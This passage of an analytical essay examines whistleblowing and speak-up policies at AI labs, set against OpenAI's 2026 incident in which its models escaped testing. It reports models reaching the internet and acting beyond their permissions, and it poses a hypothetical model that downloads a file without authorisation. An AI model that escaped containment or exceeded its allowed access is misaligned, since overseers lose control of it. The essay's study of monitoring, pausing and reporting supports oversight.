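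OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its chronology doesn't suggest that anyone kept quiet out of fear, but a company's technical report on its own failure is unlikely to reveal that, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have looked for it. The company invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to investigate, but their job was to study what the models did. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that the three had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in May. This incident has had no equivalent of the Rogers Commission, which questioned engineers and managers under oath about who had told whom.

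Months before the incident, two employees e-mailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that the executives wanted to test the models as quickly as possible so they could release them on time. The two employees said the company added no safeguards afterwards, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster.

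The executives answered the concern but overruled it, so the headline's "ignored" is not quite right. Their reason will be familiar to anyone who has read about Challenger. The employees seem to have been right about the weakness. OpenAI later estimated that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. But we don't know how many other warnings the executives received that came to nothing, so it is hard to say how unreasonable their answer looked at the time.

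The leaders might have stopped the tests in early July if the responders had been able to reach them faster, but faster access would not have helped the two employees, who already had the executives' attention.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. A week later the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that until then they had been able to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do either. They added that if people could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the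 line is".

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The statement gave no details. OpenAI later said that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with the press, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

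The researchers' accounts differ from one another and from the company's. Korbak said the company gave him only a spoken explanation, that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

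Wang had access to an executive's e-mail inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. According to the letter, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs. It also places the firings after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about secrecy. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators. Disappearing messages would help someone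 leak designs, but many people use them for ordinary privacy.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns. According to Constantin, they also complained that the company's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

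The firings could discourage people from speaking up even if OpenAI is right about them. As Morrison and Milliken argued, a story about a colleague punished for dissent can deter others even when it is inaccurate. OpenAI's employees know that three people who worked closely with outside safety groups lost their jobs, and that the company has not said publicly exactly which rule each of them broke. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but it can still publish the rule. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organizations.

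It is unclear whether the dismissals discouraged anyone from raising concerns. The main evidence that they did is the letter, written by people who had just lost their jobs and were defending their reputations. Nobody has published a comparison of how often OpenAI's staff raised concerns before and after October.

### Are AI labs unusually outspoken?

AI lab employees have raised concerns publicly, which might suggest that the labs don't have a silence problem. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for the most advanced AI to be developed more slowly. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. It is hard to think of another industry in which so many employees have publicly asked to slow the development of their own products. A researcher at Anthropic resigned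 with dire warnings about the technology's direction, and WNYC reports that the Hugging Face incident contributed to the decision.

Some OpenAI employees had raised concerns internally about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

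This evidence rules out the simplest account of silence, in which nearly everyone at a lab sees the danger and nobody mentions it. It is weaker evidence against the kind of silence that matters for accidents, in which employees don't raise specific concerns with their managers. Signing a letter about the whole industry with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling your own manager that this week's test should stop. Some executives at the top AI companies soon called for a slowdown too, so the signatories were not clearly disagreeing with their bosses. And if Sherf and colleagues are right that voice and silence are largely separate, many people at a lab could openly discuss human extinction while nobody reports a badly monitored test.

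Resignations are ambiguous too. Someone who quits in order to speak does raise the concern, but may have quit because raising it internally seemed useless or dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, reviewed six cases of publicly named whistleblowers. They include Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out in a dispute over AI ethics research, and Shane Jones, who raised concerns about violent and sexual images from a Microsoft image generator. AIWI found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that in every case the company changed something as a result. That counts against the idea that whistleblowers rush to the press. But a review of known whistleblowers leaves out everyone who tried internal channels and gave up, and everyone who never tried.

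A survey of people still working at the labs would be better evidence, but none seems to have been published. In *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, campaigners wrote that every insider they had spoken to supported publication. They had a fairly good impression of one company's system, but admitted that neither they nor the insiders really knew how well any company's system worked. Insiders who are willing to talk to campaigners are also probably not typical.

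AIWI has since begun an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them, and how their companies evaluate the concerns they do raise. The organizers plan to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet. Because participation is voluntary, people with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and the most frightened may not answer even when promised anonymity. AIWI also doesn't intend to compare companies, so the results won't show whether silence is more common at OpenAI, which accounts for most of the public evidence, or whether OpenAI is just more closely watched than its rivals.

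## What speak-up policies and whistleblower laws can change

A speak-up policy is a company's written rules on how staff raise concerns, who handles them and how the company protects people who report. Different parts of the policy help with different ways a concern can fail.

Rules on who may report, and about what, mostly affect concerns that people withhold. If a policy mentions only lawbreaking, an employee with a vaguer worry may not report it. Anonymity and a ban on retaliation make speaking up less dangerous. Telling people what became of their reports and publishing the outcomes make speaking up seem less futile. If Sherf and colleagues are right that silence depends much more on safety than on perceived impact, the protections should reduce silence more than the feedback does.

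For unrelayed concerns, the main question is who receives the report, and for overruled ones, whether anyone independent can reopen the decision.

### What the companies promise

In October 2024, after the row over its exit contracts, OpenAI became the first leading AI lab to publish its policy on raising concerns. It expanded the document from three pages to 13 in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It distinguishes misconduct, which means breaking the law or company rules, from AI safety concerns, which include any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. Staff can report either anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the compliance team runs.

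OpenAI's policy treats reports of misconduct more rigorously than safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person who raised it when its review is over, and that review is "not considered a formal investigation". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the new deadlines among the major improvements without mentioning that they don't apply to safety concerns.

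A safety review's stated goal is to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. The compliance team can take the concern to senior leadership or the board's safety committee, or it can conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. The review is a remedy for concerns that nobody passed on, such as the sightings of the agents' message board before the Hugging Face incident, but probably not for concerns that were overruled, such as the two employees' warning about poor monitoring.

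AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive at any leading lab. But AIWI found no way to appeal against an outcome and little information about how independent the compliance team is from executives. The promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce, because American technology companies can usually dismiss staff at will.

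In late 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. AIWI points out that other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not made public. What counts as a breach also changes whenever Anthropic revises the rules, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. If the company drops a commitment, employees can no longer use this policy to report a breach of that commitment.

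For the other labs, most of the information comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them in late 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies cover both credible safety concerns, even if nobody has broken a specific rule, and misleading statements to outsiders about AI. OpenAI claimed the first but not the second. xAI said its policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. All four said the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers without anyone's approval.

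Outsiders can't check most of these answers, and one they can check seems overstated. OpenAI said it fully protects staff who take concerns outside the company. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outside recipients, but OpenAI's note on its answer mentioned only government agencies. The 2026 policy adds legislatures such as Congress, but not the press.

Meta did not appear in these survey answers. Its code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy of it.

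| Company | Published rules | Covers safety concerns when nobody has broken a rule? | Allows anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, by its own account | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| xAI | None | No, by its own account | Yes, but with no specified technical safeguards |
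| Meta | General code of conduct | Unclear | Unclear, though it has a hotline |

As of June 2026, none of these companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, according to the ratings in AIWI's *AI Companies*. In a Dutch study of about 70 companies, 54 percent published such figures. Without them, an employee deciding whether to trust the channel has to rely on what coworkers say. AIWI's interviews suggest that many lab employees don't know about or understand their company's reporting system. According to one former insider, managers automatically learned who had taken the training on the system.

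OpenAI has since added a procedure for publishing incidents in which its models misbehave. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI says it will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with more time for complex cases involving other companies. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can go to senior leadership. This partly fills the gap that AIWI found on appeals, but the procedure covers what OpenAI tells the public, so an employee can't use it to get a test stopped.

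### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowing employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

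The employee can report before anyone is hurt, but has to connect what they saw with harm on that scale. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist or an outside evaluator. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, SB 53 defines employees more narrowly and sets a higher threshold than SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed a year earlier.

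SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. In January, AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit to several of the act's other requirements, including monthly updates to the person who made the report, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and an annual notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee who reads the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

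The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, among others. Whistleblowers may go straight to the authorities. They may also go public in limited circumstances, for instance if they reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The EU has also launched a tool for reporting AI concerns securely.

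The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with some support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of casualties. Congress had not enacted the bill by January 2026, and Transformer had considered its prospects poor because the Trump administration was more interested in preventing states from regulating AI. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst who spoke to Transformer, doubted that a law framed around public health would clearly cover less familiar risks, such as highly persuasive AI.

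Existing federal law can make internal reporting the riskier choice. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing, does not protect those who tell only their employer. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers try the company first, including about three-quarters of those who later received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, so we would expect internal whistleblowers to make up most retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no more dangerous.

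### A model that goes where it shouldn't

Suppose a safety tester notices that a model with no permission to use the internet has found a way to download a file. It did no damage, and the tester can't name a law that anyone has broken. The team lead wants to continue the test.

At OpenAI this would count as a safety concern, so the tester could report it anonymously, with the company's promise not to retaliate. If the compliance team concluded that the team lead had the facts and was the right person to decide, the review could end there. The tester could also propose the case for publication under the September procedure.

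Anthropic's published policy would help the tester only if continuing breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. Otherwise, the tester would depend on rules that outsiders can't read. The same goes for Google DeepMind. Judging by its survey answers, xAI's policy would not explicitly cover the concern, and outsiders can't tell whether the concern would be covered at Meta.

In California, the tester probably has the kind of job the law covers, but one downloaded file falls far short of 50 deaths. The case would be stronger if the model were also skilled at hacking and had reached other companies' systems. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer had promised in its framework to contain models during tests, the tester could report a violation without proving any danger. But this also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

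The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover any of the episode. The directive would still protect a tester who reasonably but wrongly believed that the act applied. It is less clear how much a European law would help someone fired in San Francisco.

Under the federal bill, the tester would not have to meet California's casualty threshold, but the danger would still have to be specific, and at this stage the tester has only an odd observation. The OpenAI team that noticed agents reaching the internet in May 2026 was in much the same position. These laws protect people better once a danger is obvious, when a warning is less useful.

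### Evidence that reporting channels work

In the best-known study of corporate reporting channels, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This result, which might surprise an executive worried by a busy hotline, resembles Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital units had more detected errors.

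This evidence doesn't show that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits. No one assigned hotlines to companies at random, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of accidents, especially in a field with few specific laws.

Aviation has a reporting channel designed to help prevent accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. Partly in response, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others tell NASA about hazards and their own errors.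 NASA removes their names and circulates the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

People have sent in more than two million reports, so the system evidently persuades them to speak. It is harder to establish whether it has made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The system also gives pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from punishment. That advantage would be difficult to copy at a lab, where an employee who reports an employer's decision gains nothing and may annoy the people who made it.

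But two of its features would suit AI labs. Reports go to a third party rather than to the reporter's employer or the regulator, and warnings are shared between companies. AI labs seem to have nothing similar. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, so one lab learns about another's near miss only if the other chooses to publish it.

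### Pausing by default

Reporting channels work only if someone decides to use them. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident depends less on that decision. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), software that monitors the models' reasoning now alerts researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

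OpenAI's rule reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced before the Challenger launch. It makes uncertainty a reason to stop, so a junior engineer who pauses a test is following instructions instead of defying a manager. The rule is probably the most promising measure here for concerns that would otherwise be overruled.

But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and the monitors have to recognize the problem first. Responders can also get used to alerts. People with the same attitude as the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test in June 2026 could dismiss an alert well within half an hour.

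Much of the wider plan was also unfinished in August. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it was still developing the triggers that would require staff to escalate a concern, and that it would clarify who can pause a test and who can approve a restart. It was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Outside evaluators can also find problems without waiting for an employee to come forward. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that they would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and in November the company announced that staff from four research organizations would become "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very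 narrow access, only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal chat.

One of the four, Apollo Research, described a restriction that matters more for silence. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who is afraid of management therefore can't raise concerns with them confidentially. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there is a process for getting the company's response to things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The assessors may still find technical problems that nobody at the company has noticed, which no speak-up policy could do.

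The program is also voluntary. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Karl Koch and two co-authors objected that under such arrangements a company shares only what it wants to. Koch runs AIWI, so he has a stake in the argument, but the objection is fair because OpenAI sets the terms of access and can presumably change them.

### Secrecy and regulators

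AI companies have real reasons to control what employees disclose. An employee who publishes details of a security flaw may help attackers, and a rival would pay a great deal for the design of a leading model. Transformer notes that executives also fear staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, openly support SB 53.

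This is a good argument against a general right to publish, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator. Governments already handle companies' confidential information, and a report to an attorney general doesn't make a model's design public. OpenAI's policy lets staff go to outside authorities without notifying the company first, so the company accepts this distinction, at least on paper.

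A regulator who receives a report may not understand why it matters that a model downloaded a file, and may have no power to act if the company has broken no law. The people best able to judge such a report often work at organizations like METR and Apollo Research, which OpenAI does not name among its outside authorities. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. A researcher who discusses a worrying test with an outside expert may consider it safety work, while the company treats it as a leak. The dispute over the October dismissals is partly about which disclosures count as leaks.

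AIWI offers a partial way around this through Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. That might help someone work out whether a worry is reasonable, but it can't replace an evaluator who can look at the test itself. The company or a law would have to let employees and evaluators talk in confidence.
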